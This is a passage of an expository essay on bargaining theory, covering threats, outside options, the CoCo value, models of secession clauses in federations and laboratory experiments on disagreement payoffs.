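Nash's 1950 paper ruled out choosing threats by assuming that neither person could affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) dropped that assumption. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail, and these declarations determine the disagreement point from which they bargain. Since only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters, one party chooses its threat to maximize that difference and the other to minimize it. Their interests are completely opposed at this stage, even though both want an agreement.

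Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) give a small example in *Cooperative strategic games*. Player 1 can take part in a project or refuse. If player 1 refuses, both players get nothing. Player 2 chooses between a version of the project that gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 5, and a version that gives them 2 and 4. Without negotiation, player 1 would take part for a payoff of 1, since that beats nothing, and player 2 would get 5. But if player 1 can commit to refusing, the disagreement payoffs are equal, and the players split the total of 6 equally, getting 3 each. Player 2 gives up 2 units to avoid a refusal that would have reduced player 1's payoff by only 1.

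A threat wins a player a smaller share if carrying it out would hurt that player more. In a second version of the example, refusing leaves player 1 with −1 whenever player 2 has chosen the first version of the project. This change lowers player 1's share from 3 to 2.5. An older measure of bargaining strength, from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, gives player 1 a share of 3.5 in both versions of the example. It includes the damage that player 1 could do to player 2 but not the harm that player 1 would suffer by doing it.

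Threats can also leave someone worse off than if negotiation had been impossible. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a report on cooperation between agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate, describes two players who would each get 3 by doing what is best for themselves. Player 2 could instead take an action that reduces its own payoff by 1 and player 1's by 6. When the two bargain with that action as player 2's threat, player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 4.75. The Nash solution guarantees each party at least its disagreement payoff, but this protects player 1 very little if player 2 can choose that payoff.

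These results require threats to be binding. If the talks failed, A would prefer to keep its 5 units and leave the railway open, so B has reason to doubt the threat. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, stress that Nash's theory of threats means little unless each party has committed itself in advance. They share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that people can often make such commitments. They also describe a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which backing down from a demand carries an uncertain penalty. Talks in that model sometimes fail, and a larger penalty does not necessarily make failure rarer.

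Long relationships may help make threats believable. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcement is much less of a problem when parties interact repeatedly and can sign contracts. Regions of a federation deal with each other year after year, so the chosen-threat model may describe them better than it describes two strangers.

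An AI that calculated a bargain could remove the need to enforce threats. If its rule takes each group's most effective threat as given and calculates the disagreement point from those threats, no group has to convince the others that it would carry out its threat, because the designers would have given every threat full credibility by choosing that rule.

### The CoCo value

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives a convenient way to calculate the same result. The paper's CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value comes from splitting any two-player game into a team game and a contest. In the team game, both players receive the average of their payoffs, and in the contest, one player wins half the difference between the payoffs and the other loses it. Each player's value is the highest payoff possible in the team game plus the payoff that player can guarantee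 in the contest.

In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose each day between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other earns $1, and if they choose the same place they share its customers equally. The best plan sends the first vendor to the beach and the second to the airport, for a total of $680. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. The team game gives each vendor half of the $680, or $340, and the contest shifts $100 from the second vendor to the first, so the values are $440 and $240. To reach these values, the first vendor makes $600 at the beach and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport.

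The Nash formula gives the same answer with 340 in place of 50 and disagreement payoffs of $300 and $100. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that all the major solutions in which players choose their threats agree when two players can pay each other. This result requires binding deals and players who value each additional dollar equally. A bargain among idealized values would need a substitute for money, such as a transferable claim on resources.

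The threat in the hot-dog example is ordinary competition, because each vendor would go to the beach anyway. But the CoCo value also rewards options whose only use is to hurt someone. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, describes a player who gains access to an action they have no interest in taking but their opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. The difference between the two players' disagreement payoffs shifts by $1,000, so the player can demand $500 for not taking the action. Everyone then has an incentive to invent worse ways of hurting the others, even if nobody ever uses them.

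Diffractor traces the problem to the condition that an additional option never lowers a player's value, one of five conditions from which Kalai and Kalai derive the CoCo value. Kalai and Kalai defend this condition as natural for an arbitrator, who wants the parties to reveal all their options so that they can reach the largest total. Diffractor's counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a steering wheel makes this driver worse off, because the opponent can then demand that they take turns swerving.

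The example shows that it can be reasonable to give way to someone who can't avoid doing harm, but not to someone who can. The CoCo value treats the two alike. Diffractor and others have looked for rules that give threats less weight, mostly by changing the disagreement point.

### When an exit payoff changes nothing

The calculations so far assume that both parties receive their disagreement payoffs if the talks fail, but they don't specify how the talks would end. In the main rival model, A and B take turns making offers, and whoever rejects an offer makes the next one. Both lose from delay, so neither wants the talks to go on for long.

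Suppose a total of 100 loses 10% of its value after every rejection. Whoever makes an offer keeps x and has to give the other side what it could get by rejecting the offer and making its own, which is 90% of x. So 100 − x equals 0.9x, and x is about 52.6. If the loss is only 1%, x is about 50.3. When offers follow one another quickly, it hardly matters who goes first, and two equally patient parties get about 50 each.

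A may also have an outside option, a payoff that it can take by walking out after rejecting an offer. If this option is worth 40, A would rather make a counteroffer worth about 50 than walk out. B knows this, so it can ignore A's threat to leave, and the parties still divide the total equally. If the option is worth 60, A would leave rather than accept 50, so B has to offer 60. B does not have to offer more, because A has no better alternative. Economists call this result the outside option principle.

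The table compares the two models at different exit payoffs for A, assuming B would get nothing by leaving and neither side gets anything while talks are stalled.

| A's exit payoff | A's share if exit is the disagreement point | A's share if exit is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |

In the right-hand column, A never receives more than the larger of 50 and its exit payoff. The principle thus fits the distinction between warnings and threats. If A truthfully warns that it would be better off outside, its share rises just enough to keep it in, but a threat to leave for something worse has no effect. Under this model, the trade treaty raises North's share from 50 to 55, rather than from 55 to 62.5.

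The principle also makes most threats of harm useless. If A could get 40 by leaving and B could get 10, cutting B's exit payoff to zero has no effect, because B was not going to leave anyway. Harm still helps A if B's outside option is good enough to affect the bargain. If B could get 60 by leaving and A can reduce that to 52, B's share falls by the same amount. A can also gain by harming B during the talks, as in a strike or a blockade.

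### What decides between the two models

Whether an exit payoff belongs in the disagreement point depends on what drives the parties to agree. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a model in which bargainers are impatient with one in which they fear that the negotiation will break down. As the delay or risk of breakdown after each rejection becomes very small, the outcomes of both models approach the Nash solution, provided each is matched with the right disagreement point. In a 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues explain how to choose that point by separating three ways a negotiation can fail.

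- One side walks out. The payoffs from walking out matter only if at least one side would get more than its bargained share.
- An outside event ends the talks. If the parties mainly fear this, what they would get after such a breakdown is the disagreement point.
- The talks go on forever. If the parties mainly dislike delay, what they receive during the stalemate is the disagreement point.

The same 40 units can therefore count fully or not at all. If A can get them only by deciding to leave, B can ignore them as long as A's share is larger than 40. But if a political crisis might split the union against both sides' wishes, the 40 units are part of the disagreement point, and A's leverage no longer depends on whether it would choose to leave.

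When delay and the risk of breakdown both matter, A's share falls between what it would get in the two pure cases. Suppose a crisis would leave A with 40 and B with 10, neither receives anything while they negotiate, and both discount the future at 10% a year. If the chance of a crisis is also 10% a year, the model halves the breakdown payoffs, so the disagreement point is (20, 5) and A's share is 57.5. This is halfway between the 50 that A would get if only delay mattered and the 65 it would get if only breakdown did.

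Patience can matter as much as exit. If neither side has a useful outside option and A discounts the future at half B's rate, A gets about two thirds of the total. The survey also covers the case where bargainers pay a fixed cost for each round of talks, such as lawyers' fees. In that case, the one with the lower cost can get the entire surplus, however small the difference.

In an existing federation, a stalemate usually means that the current arrangement continues. A region that receives 45 and could get 40 outside then has little to bargain with, since the others can refuse its demands without losing anything. If it received only 35, it could expect to be raised to 40. The rules for leaving can change this. Suppose a region that gives notice leaves automatically on a fixed date unless everyone agrees otherwise. Failure to agree then means separation, and the bargain moves closer to the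 one in which exit is the disagreement point. A region that would never have left might give notice just to get better terms for staying.

The designers of an imagined negotiation also have to decide whether delay makes the groups worse off and how the talks can fail, because no time passes in it and no crisis can interrupt it. If they say that failed talks give every group its exit payoff, they have chosen the model in which a better exit always helps. If they say that a delegate can collect the exit payoff only by leaving, a small exit advantage may not help at all.

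The outside option principle also depends on the order of moves. In the standard version, A can leave only after rejecting an offer from B, so B always has a last chance to keep A in. Avner Shaked studied a version in which A can leave right after B rejects A's offer, as a trader might by hanging up the telephone. A can then say that its offer is final, and the model has several possible outcomes. B believes the ultimatum in some and ignores it in others, and rationality alone does not determine which occurs.

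Tyson (2004), in *Iterative Dominance and Sequential Bargaining*, objects more generally that models of alternating offers derive bargaining power from whose turn it is to propose. Real negotiations seldom have fixed turns. The objection is weaker when offers follow one another quickly, because the advantage of going first almost disappears, but it is still a reason not to treat these models' exact predictions as facts about real bargaining. The outside option principle has some empirical support, as *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) found that it predicted laboratory bargains well compared with the conventional use of exit payoffs as the disagreement point.

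### More than two groups

The Nash solution extends easily to many groups if any refusal ends cooperation for everyone. If income is freely divisible, each group receives its disagreement payoff plus an equal part of the surplus. For example, if three groups produce 100 units together and would get 40, 10 and 10 alone, the surplus is 40. Each group gains about 13.3, so their shares are about 53.3, 23.3 and 23.3.

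A group's own exit payoff matters more as the number of groups grows. Raising it by one unit raises the group's share by half a unit when there are two groups, but by nine tenths when there are ten, because the group keeps the whole unit and loses only a tenth of it through the smaller surplus. With ten groups, lowering one other group's exit payoff by a unit adds only a tenth of a unit to a group's share. A threat of harm therefore gains a group much in a large union only if it would hurt many of the others at once. A group that could lower the exit payoffs of all nine others by one unit each would gain nine tenths of a unit.

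In real unions, one group's refusal rarely ends cooperation among the rest, and several groups can leave together. Treutlein gives an example with three players who would get 3 each on their own. Players 1 and 2 would get 5 each by cooperating as a pair. They can also benefit player 3 greatly, but player 3 can do little for them. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. Everyone does better than alone, but player 3 gains most while contributing least, and players 1 and 2 have a good reason to leave together because they would then get 5 each.

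In economics, the core is the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on by leaving. In this example, it includes (5, 5, 3), which gives player 3 only what it could get alone. Keeping coalitions from leaving may therefore require giving up the equal division of gains. A small group's share also depends both on how it would fare alone and on which partners it could leave with.

Sometimes no division is safe. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players acting separately would get 5, 5 and 15, because player 3 benefits from what the other two do for their own reasons. If players 1 and 2 cooperate, they get 8 each and player 3 falls to 5. To keep everyone in, an agreement would have to give players 1 and 2 at least 8 each and player 3 at least 15, but no feasible agreement does. Player 3 gets 15 only if the other two don't cooperate, so that figure is a poor guide to what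 player 3 can insist on once they are free to cooperate.

The alternating-offers model gives much less informative predictions with more than two parties. Binmore and colleagues describe another example by Shaked, in which three players take turns proposing how to divide a cake and both others must accept. Unless delay greatly reduces the value of what the players receive, any division is compatible with rational play. If a player tries to get more than the expected share, the others can come to expect a new division that rewards whoever refuses the proposal. Economists can restore a single prediction by requiring players to ignore past behavior, but this adds an assumption about how people form expectations.

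Kohlberg and Neyman extend the theory of chosen threats to many players by calculating the largest lead that each possible coalition could guarantee itself. A coalition's lead is its members' total payoff minus the total payoff of everyone else. A player's value is the average of these guaranteed leads over the coalitions that include the player, with equal weight for each coalition size.

They apply this to a regulator who can either approve all of a large number of building projects or block them all. Each project is worth one unit to its owner, and the regulator gets nothing directly from either decision. In a coalition with more than half of the owners, the regulator would approve the projects, since the coalition gains more than the outsiders do. In a coalition with fewer than half, the regulator would block them. The coalition's lead over the outsiders is zero for the smaller coalitions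 and rises steadily to the full value of the projects for the larger ones. It averages about 25% of that value, which is what the regulator can expect in side payments.

If two regulators must both approve, they get about 42% between them, and if many approvals are required, the regulators get nearly everything. If either of two regulators can approve the projects alone, they get only about 8% between them, because the owners can switch from one to the other. A party that can block an agreement can therefore get a large share even if it has nothing to gain outside the agreement, but the size of that share depends on whether others can give the same approval. A rule that every group must accept the aggregate would put each group in the position of a regulator whose approval is required.

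### Unanimity, majority and hidden exit payoffs

So far, everyone has known what the others would get without an agreement. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, study a vote in which this is uncertain. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, here 100 points, among herself and two responders. Each responder's payoff if the talks break down is either high or low, and only he knows which. If the first proposal fails, the talks may end, or the proposer may make one more offer. Under unanimity she needs both responders' votes, and under majority rule she needs only one.

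Suppose the proposer concludes from the first vote that one responder would get 30 from a breakdown and the other 10. Under unanimity, she offers them exactly those amounts and keeps 60. Under majority rule, she offers 10 to the responder with the lower breakdown payoff and keeps 90, so the responder with a reputation for a high breakdown payoff gets nothing.

This affects how responders vote on the first proposal. Under unanimity, a responder whose true breakdown payoff is 10 may reject a proposal he wants to pass, because voting no makes him look like someone who needs 30. Under majority rule, the same vote could get him excluded. Responders therefore demand more under unanimity, and the first proposal is more likely to fail, even though agreement would be better for the group in every case Piazolo and Vanberg consider.

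They note that related models reach similar conclusions. Miller and colleagues (2018) assumed that everyone knows the breakdown payoffs, and found that a high payoff helps the bargainer who has it under unanimity but can hurt that bargainer under majority rule. Ma (2023) studied bargainers who pretend to be too stubborn to compromise, and found that the possibility of being excluded under majority rule removes their reason to pretend.

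Unanimity still has the advantage that nobody can lose from a decision that everyone has to accept, as the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pointed out in the 1960s. Majority rule removes a responder's incentive to exaggerate, but it also removes this protection. In the example above, the excluded responder gets nothing under majority rule, when he would have had 30 without any agreement.

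Under majority rule, a high breakdown payoff hurts a responder only because he must accept the result when outvoted. If he could leave after losing the vote and still collect his 30, the proposer would have to offer him at least that much whenever she would lose more than that from his departure. A right to leave can therefore restore much of the bargaining power that a veto would give him, along with the incentive to exaggerate how well he would do outside.

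## Models of federations with and without an exit clause

The Nash and alternating-offers models treat a union as a sum of money to divide. A real union also has rules about who may propose a division, what a minority can do about a proposal it dislikes, and whether members may leave. In a model that includes these rules, a right to secede can change what the majority proposes, and a region that foresees this may refuse to join a union without such a right. Economists and political scientists have built such models since the 1980s, and the results only partly support Sunstein's advice to omit the right to secede.

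### Three earlier models

In *Secession and the Limits of Taxation* (1987), the economists James Buchanan (not the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who criticized Sunstein) and Roger Faith treated secession as a limit on what a majority can take. In their model, a ruling coalition taxes everyone, pays for public goods such as defense, and keeps the rest. A group that objects can secede and provide its own public goods, but with fewer people to share the cost. Suppose defense costs 100 units however many people it protects. In a country of 100 people, that is 1 unit each, but a group of 20 would pay 5 each on its own. The coalition can therefore charge the group's members up to 5 units each and keep 4. Rota Graziosi (2003), in *The theory of 'Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)*, pointed out that the model ignores how separation affects markets and private incomes. If leaving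 also cost each member 3 units in lost trade, the coalition could charge 8. Sunstein worried that a region would use the right to exit strategically. In this model, exit restrains strategic behavior by the majority, though it also protects a rich group that doesn't want to share.

In *Constitutional Secession Clauses*, Chen and Ordeshook (1994) asked why a written clause would influence a region that wants to leave. Their model has three regions that produce more together than apart and divide the income in fixed shares. One region can try to secede in any period. If both of the others punish it, it stays and receives a smaller share for that period, though the other two also lose something by punishing it. If either of them refuses, the union dissolves. Suppose each region would have 1 unit alone and the union produces 4.5, of which the first region gets 0.8, or 0.5 when the others punish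 it. The other two get 1.85 each in normal periods. If each expects the other to help, both are willing to give up a good deal to save the union, so the first region stays and accepts 0.8. But if each expects the other to do nothing, punishing alone is pointless, and the first region leaves. Both sets of expectations are self-fulfilling, and a constitutional clause can settle which one people hold.

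This shows how Sunstein's idea of precommitment could work. The model can't confirm his fear of blackmail, because the shares are fixed and a region can't demand a larger one. The ban on secession also keeps the first region in a union that leaves it worse off than independence would. Chen and Ordeshook acknowledge that a region expecting permanent disadvantage would not want such a ban, and they leave open whether a right to secede would lead to fairer shares.

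*Optimal secession rules* (Bordignon and Brusco, 2001) models unions that may turn out badly. According to *I am leaving EU* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016), the model has two identical countries and two periods. Chance affects how much the union is worth in the second period, when each country can accept what the union gives it or start a secession war. An exit clause helps then by allowing a peaceful departure. But the benefits in the first period depend on how long people expect the union to last, and a clause may reduce them by making a breakup more likely. Suppose a clause had a 10% chance of preventing 20 units of war damage, an expected gain of 2. If it also discouraged investment worth 3, the founders would do better without it. The model thus supports Sunstein's worry about long-term planning, but only as one side of a trade-off. Since the countries are identical, the model has little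 bearing on whether strong regions would exploit weak ones.

Huysmans and Crombez object that Chen and Ordeshook assume a union is always worth preserving, that a ban always works, and that leaving under a clause is free. They propose exit penalties that vary with circumstances. If a departing region had to compensate the others for all their losses, for example, it would leave only when it gained more than they lost. The penalty can't usefully exceed what the region would lose by seceding unlawfully, because the region would then ignore the clause.

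### Two states with unequal influence

Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025), in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, take up the question that Chen and Ordeshook left open. They let politics determine the shares, and they let the two states choose at the outset whether to form a union and whether to include an exit right. The model works as follows:

- In each period, one state holds the majority. The stronger state holds it with probability p, which is at least one half.
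- A union makes the states more productive, multiplying their combined output by K.
- The majority proposes how to divide the income. The minority can accept, or it can block the proposal. Each state then gets what it would produce alone, minus a deadlock cost c.
- If the union has an exit right, the minority can also secede. Each state then pays a cost s once and produces alone from then on.

Suppose each state would produce 1 unit alone and K is 1.5, so the union produces 3. Each state loses 0.4 from deadlock and 0.2 from secession, and a unit next period is worth 0.9 units now.

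Without an exit right, the minority gets 0.60 by blocking, so the majority offers exactly 0.60 and keeps 2.40. The weaker state averages at least the 1 unit it would have alone only if p, its probability of being in the minority, is at most about 0.78. At p = 0.85 the average is 0.87, so the weaker state refuses to join.

Both states lose by this, since each could have had 1.50. The stronger state could promise an equal split to get the union started, but the promise would not be credible, because once the union existed, the stronger state could offer 0.60 and the weaker one would still accept. The exit right gives the weaker state a way to respond if the stronger one breaks its promise.

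At p = 0.85, a weaker state that secedes gets 0.80 in the current period and 1 in every later period. With later income discounted, that is worth 9.8 units today. To keep it in the union, the stronger state has to make staying worth 9.8 as well. Let V be the value of membership to the weaker state before anyone knows who will hold the majority in the next period. With probability 0.85 it will be in the minority and get an offer that makes staying worth 9.8, and with probability 0.15 it will be in the majority, take 2.40 and remain a member. So

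V = 0.85 × 9.8 + 0.15 × (2.40 + 0.9V),

which gives V of about 10.05. Future membership is therefore worth about 9.04 today, and the stronger state has to offer the remaining 0.76 now. The exit right raises the offer from 0.60 to 0.76, and the weaker state's average rises to 1.005, just enough to make joining worthwhile. The stronger state averages 1.995. It would prefer the 2.13 it could expect in a union without exit, but the weaker state would not join that union.

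The table shows the same calculation for different degrees of imbalance.

| p | Offer without exit right | Offer with exit right | Weaker state's average without | Weaker state's average with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.140 | 1.140 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.960 | 1.015 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.870 | 1.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.690 | 0.987 |

The right to secede affects the division of income although no state ever uses it, because the majority knows which offers would make the minority leave and avoids them. Someone who counted only secessions would wrongly conclude that the clause had no effect.

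The right to leave makes no difference until p reaches about 0.77. Below that point, the weaker state expects to be in the majority often enough that it would not leave even when offered 0.60, and the stronger state knows this. The threshold depends on how productive the union is. It would fall to about 0.65 if K were 1.2, because the weaker state would have less to lose by leaving, and rise to about 0.85 if K were 2.

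An exit right also fails if the imbalance is extreme. Because a state loses 0.2 by leaving, the majority can keep the weaker state slightly worse off than it would be alone, and the weaker state has to make up for this in the periods when it holds the majority. When p is 0.875 or higher, those periods are too rare, and the weaker state will not join even with an exit right. When p is between about 0.78 and 0.875, a union can form only with an exit right. Leventoglu and colleagues suggest that this is why minorities in Burma and Ethiopia insisted on having one.

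They assume that secession causes a smaller loss than deadlock, partly to simplify the mathematics, but the assumption has a large effect on the result. As the loss from secession, s, rises from 0.2 toward 0.4, the upper limit falls from 0.875 toward 0.78, where the weaker state would join even without an exit right. When the loss is that large, an exit right makes no additional unions possible. This is a problem for the qualified rights that Allen Buchanan favored, because the conditions that filter out frivolous threats can also make the right too weak to persuade a vulnerable region to join.

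Even when the exit right works, the weaker state gains very little from it. The union produces 1 unit per period more than the states would have alone, and at p = 0.85 the weaker state receives only 0.005 of that surplus. This follows the outside option principle, since the majority concedes just enough to prevent a departure.

### Substitutes for an exit right

Founders can also protect a weaker state by giving it more influence. Equal representation in a senate, for example, lowers p. If it lowered p from 0.85 to 0.70, the weaker state would average 1.14 without an exit right, compared with 1.005 with one at the original p. The stronger state would average 1.86 instead of 1.995, so it would rather grant the exit right than accept equal representation.

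In *Heterogeneity, Vetoes and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, Huysmans (2018) finds the same conflict of interest in a model with a core that controls the legislature and a periphery with different needs. Suppose joining is initially worth 20 to the core and 10 to the periphery, but the core can then pass laws that benefit itself at the periphery's expense. The periphery would lose 5 by seceding unlawfully. The core's best policy depends on how the constitution protects the periphery.

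| Protection | Amount the core takes | Core's gain from the union | Periphery's gain from the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 35 | −5 |
| Exit right | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Veto | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The periphery will not join without protection, and it would rather have a veto than an exit right, while the core would rather grant an exit right. But if the two blocs were similar enough that the core could take at most 10, the periphery could join safely without either. *The Political Economy of Sustainable Federations* (2000) describes another model in which fair rules can be enough. In that model, a federation does worse than separation if one district's representative makes policy, but better if it uses an egalitarian bargaining rule that the districts can trust to last.

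Leventoglu and colleagues agree with Sunstein that checks and balances, civil rights and judicial review can replace an exit right, but they see some advantages in exit. A region that can leave doesn't need a court to enforce policy changes on its behalf. Founders also don't have to list in advance every interest that a majority might threaten. But an exit right protects only against serious abuses. At p = 0.70, the weaker state still gets only 0.60 whenever it is in the minority, even with an exit right. A region also has to decide collectively to leave, while an individual can often go to court over a guaranteed right.

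Leventoglu and colleagues also argue that a right to exit may be easier to reconcile with democracy than a veto, because it lets a minority opt out without imposing a decision on anyone else. This is true when a minority actually leaves, but in their model the right works by making the majority change its decision, much like the unwritten veto that Sunstein feared.

### When exit weakens enforcement

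An exit right can enforce the founding bargain if the weaker state has no better way to restrain the stronger one. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar, 2006) models the opposite case, a union of equals that restrain each other. Each government benefits when the others follow common rules, such as free trade, but would like to break them itself. The governments can't observe each other perfectly, so they all retaliate by complying less whenever the overall level of violations appears too high. In one of Bednar's examples, three governments each hold back one ninth of the full contribution. According to the model's formula, halving the punishment would double that to two ninths.

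Leaving is most attractive when a round of retaliation begins, because every member is about to suffer. Suppose a well-functioning union is worth 100 to each member, but only 60 at the start of a severe punishment. If the exit payoff is 50, members would stay through the punishment. If it is 70, they would leave, so the union has to use milder punishments. These deter fewer violations, and the union may then be worth only 95 to each member. Now suppose members can expect at most 80 at the start of any punishment. With an exit payoff of 85, no stable union is possible, and everyone gets 85 when they could have had 100. The exit option benefits members only if it is worth more than 100, and then they should leave even a well-functioning union.

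Bednar concludes that members with a moderate exit payoff should voluntarily make leaving as costly as possible. This is the clearest formal support for Sunstein's waiver, and it doesn't depend on bluffing or a powerful region. But it does assume that the members are equal and can punish each other effectively. A small state that is nearly always in the minority may have no comparable way to punish its partner except by leaving, so giving up exit may leave it with no penalty to impose. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that the waiver suits balanced unions better than lopsided ones.

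### What the models leave out

Suppose the periphery in the example above has an exit right and announces that it will leave if the core takes anything. The core can still take 10, because everyone knows the periphery would lose nothing by staying. Huysmans argues, against Sunstein, that to the extent that real negotiators are this well informed, they have no reason to expect a stream of purely strategic threats.

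But this assumes nobody can bluff successfully. If the weaker state convinced its partner that it would produce 1.1 units a period after secession instead of 1, the offer at p = 0.85 would rise from 0.76 to about 0.87, even if the claim were false. A partner that wrongly dismissed a true claim would lose the union. Bordignon and Brusco find that hidden information makes a federation harder to keep together and can lead to a secession war. The central government may also bluff. In Anesi (2010), a ruling majority may commit itself to rules protecting minorities because those rules stop its own better-informed policymakers from bluffing.

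Regions can also change their real prospects outside the federation. In *Political bargaining in a federation* (2004), regions with an option to secede may distort their policies to strengthen their bargaining positions. For example, a region might build its own costly port instead of using a shared one, to make a future departure more plausible. The resulting waste can make the federation unattractive even to the minority the option was supposed to protect. Requiring a majority of the region's voters to approve secession, instead of leaving the choice to its legislature, restores efficiency in that model. The model by Leventoglu and colleagues can't capture such behavior because its states have fixed prospects outside the union.

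They also treat each state as a single decision-maker. A regional leader might gain office and prestige from independence even if most residents would lose income. The leader's threat to leave could then be believable even though the region as a whole would be better off staying. The model has only two states, so it leaves out coalitions of regions that might leave together.

The model also doesn't let the states' choices depend on how they treated each other in the past. Leventoglu and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that long-term strategies are less believable when regional governments change. But the restriction rules out reciprocity and reputation. A stronger state might treat a weaker one well because it expects to be in the minority itself one day, which would reduce the need for an exit right. A weaker state might carry out a threat even when doing so hurts it, so that others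 take it seriously later, which would make Sunstein's fears more realistic.

None of these models tests the deliberation claim. The players choose actions by calculating payoffs, and they never persuade each other or change their minds about what they want. Bednar concludes that exit reduces "voice", Hirschman's term for speaking up instead of leaving. But in that model, voice means pressure on other governments to comply, which can work without anyone hearing a better argument.

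### Protection or blackmail

Leventoglu and colleagues and Sunstein describe much the same sequence, in which a majority considering a decision realizes that a region might leave and gives that region more than it otherwise would. Leventoglu and colleagues regard this as protection, while Sunstein regards it as blackmail. Which word fits depends on how the region would fare in the union if it could not leave.

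At p = 0.85, the weaker state would average 0.87 without an exit right, less than the 1 unit it would have had outside the union. The right adds 0.135, of which 0.13 only makes up this shortfall, so "protection" is the better word. At p = 0.70, the state already averages 1.14 without the right. Winning more by threatening to leave would be extortion, because the union already benefits both states. In the model, such a threat fails because nobody believes it. Sunstein's argument therefore depends on something the model leaves out, such as a successful bluff or a leader who would gain personally from independence.

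To tell the two cases apart, one would have to know whether the majority regularly outvotes the region on matters it cares about, and whether the region's losses outweigh what it gains from membership. A complaint about a single law is not enough, because the tobacco region may lose the vote on the tax and still do well from the union overall.

The comparison becomes harder if a state's prospects outside the union improve. Suppose that at p = 0.70 a trade treaty like North's would give the weaker state 1.3 units a period after secession. The state now has a real reason to leave, and its average in the union rises from 1.14 to about 1.33. Sunstein would call the treaty irrelevant to the union's decisions, but the state could reply that staying means giving up a real opportunity. Whether its demand is fair depends on whether it owes its partner the terms on which it joined or may ask for as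 much as it now gives up by staying.

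## Laboratory experiments on outside options and vetoes

Experimenters can assign people exit payoffs, change them between rounds and measure how the bargains change, which nobody can do with real regions. The participants are mostly students dividing small sums of real money. They usually get more when their exit payoffs rise, though not by as much as bargaining theory predicts. Under majority rule, a high exit payoff can even put them at a disadvantage.

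### When an alternative affects the bargain

The outside option principle predicted bargains well in *An Outside Option Experiment* by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton. The principle gives no weight to an exit payoff smaller than an equal share, so for such payoffs it predicts the same half-each division as a simple fairness norm. People who split equally unless one of them would then walk out may be reasoning as the model assumes, or they may just think equal shares are fair as long as nobody would get more by leaving. Small exit payoffs win few concessions under either explanation, but the two could predict different bargains among negotiators with different ideas of fairness.

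Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, ran a broader test with 32 versions of the game, using two settings each for the cost of delay, the chance that the talks would end, the second mover's outside option, the right to opt out and the order of moves. The results largely refuted the theory's exact predictions, and the bargainers often failed to get everything available to them. People without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this.

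The theory predicted the direction of change better. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports that when bargaining positions changed in Kahn and Murnighan's experiment, behavior shifted 48% to 88% as far as predicted, depending on which demands or payoffs are measured.

### How much of an advantage people use

In another kind of experiment, both people automatically receive known sums if they fail to agree. Exit is then the disagreement point, and the Nash solution predicts that raising one person's disagreement payoff by one unit will raise that person's share by half a unit.

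Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested this with disagreement payoffs drawn at random between 5% and 45% of the total. In one version, each person made a single demand without seeing the other's, and both received their disagreement payoffs if the demands exceeded the total. In the other, they could exchange offers freely until time ran out. An extra unit of disagreement payoff raised a person's demand by about 0.2 units in the first version and 0.3 in the second. At those rates, a region whose exit payoff rose from 20 to 40 would gain 4 or 6 units, not the predicted 10. The response was also weaker than predicted in later rounds, after people had practiced, and when the experimenters moderately changed the stakes.

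One possible explanation is that people don't feel entitled to an advantage they got by chance. So in a 2017 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich had 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen earn their disagreement payoffs. Each spent five minutes turning letters into numbers, at 15 pence per "word", and then bargained with another participant over £10. Some were given shorter words, so they could finish more. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person earned a disagreement payoff above £5, so an equal split would have left that person with less than no deal.

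The table shows how strongly demands responded to the two disagreement payoffs together, as a percentage of the predicted response.

| | Neither disagreement payoff above half | One disagreement payoff above half |
|---|---|---|
| **Single simultaneous demands** | 27% | 70% |
| **Free exchange of offers** | 67% | 82% |

Only the 82% figure is statistically compatible with the full predicted response. Equal splits seem to account for much of the pattern. When neither person's disagreement payoff was above half, 54% of agreements in the simultaneous version and 42% in the free version were equal splits. When one person's was above half, these figures fell to 5% and 8%. North's trade treaty raises North's exit payoff from 40 to 55 out of 100, which would put North in the position where participants used their advantage most fully.

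The rules of the negotiation also affected the results. When two people each make a single demand at the same time, they have to guess what the other will ask for, and half is an obvious guess. People who could exchange offers had less need to guess, and they reached agreement in 80% of cases, compared with 62% for those making simultaneous demands. They also used more of their bargaining power. This suggests that some of the restraint in the simultaneous version was caution about missing a deal rather than generosity.

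The 27% response to earned payoffs in the simultaneous version was, if anything, weaker than the response to random payoffs in 2013. But the two experiments differ in other ways, and a later working paper by Feltovich, which varied only how people got their payoffs, found a slightly stronger response when they earned them.

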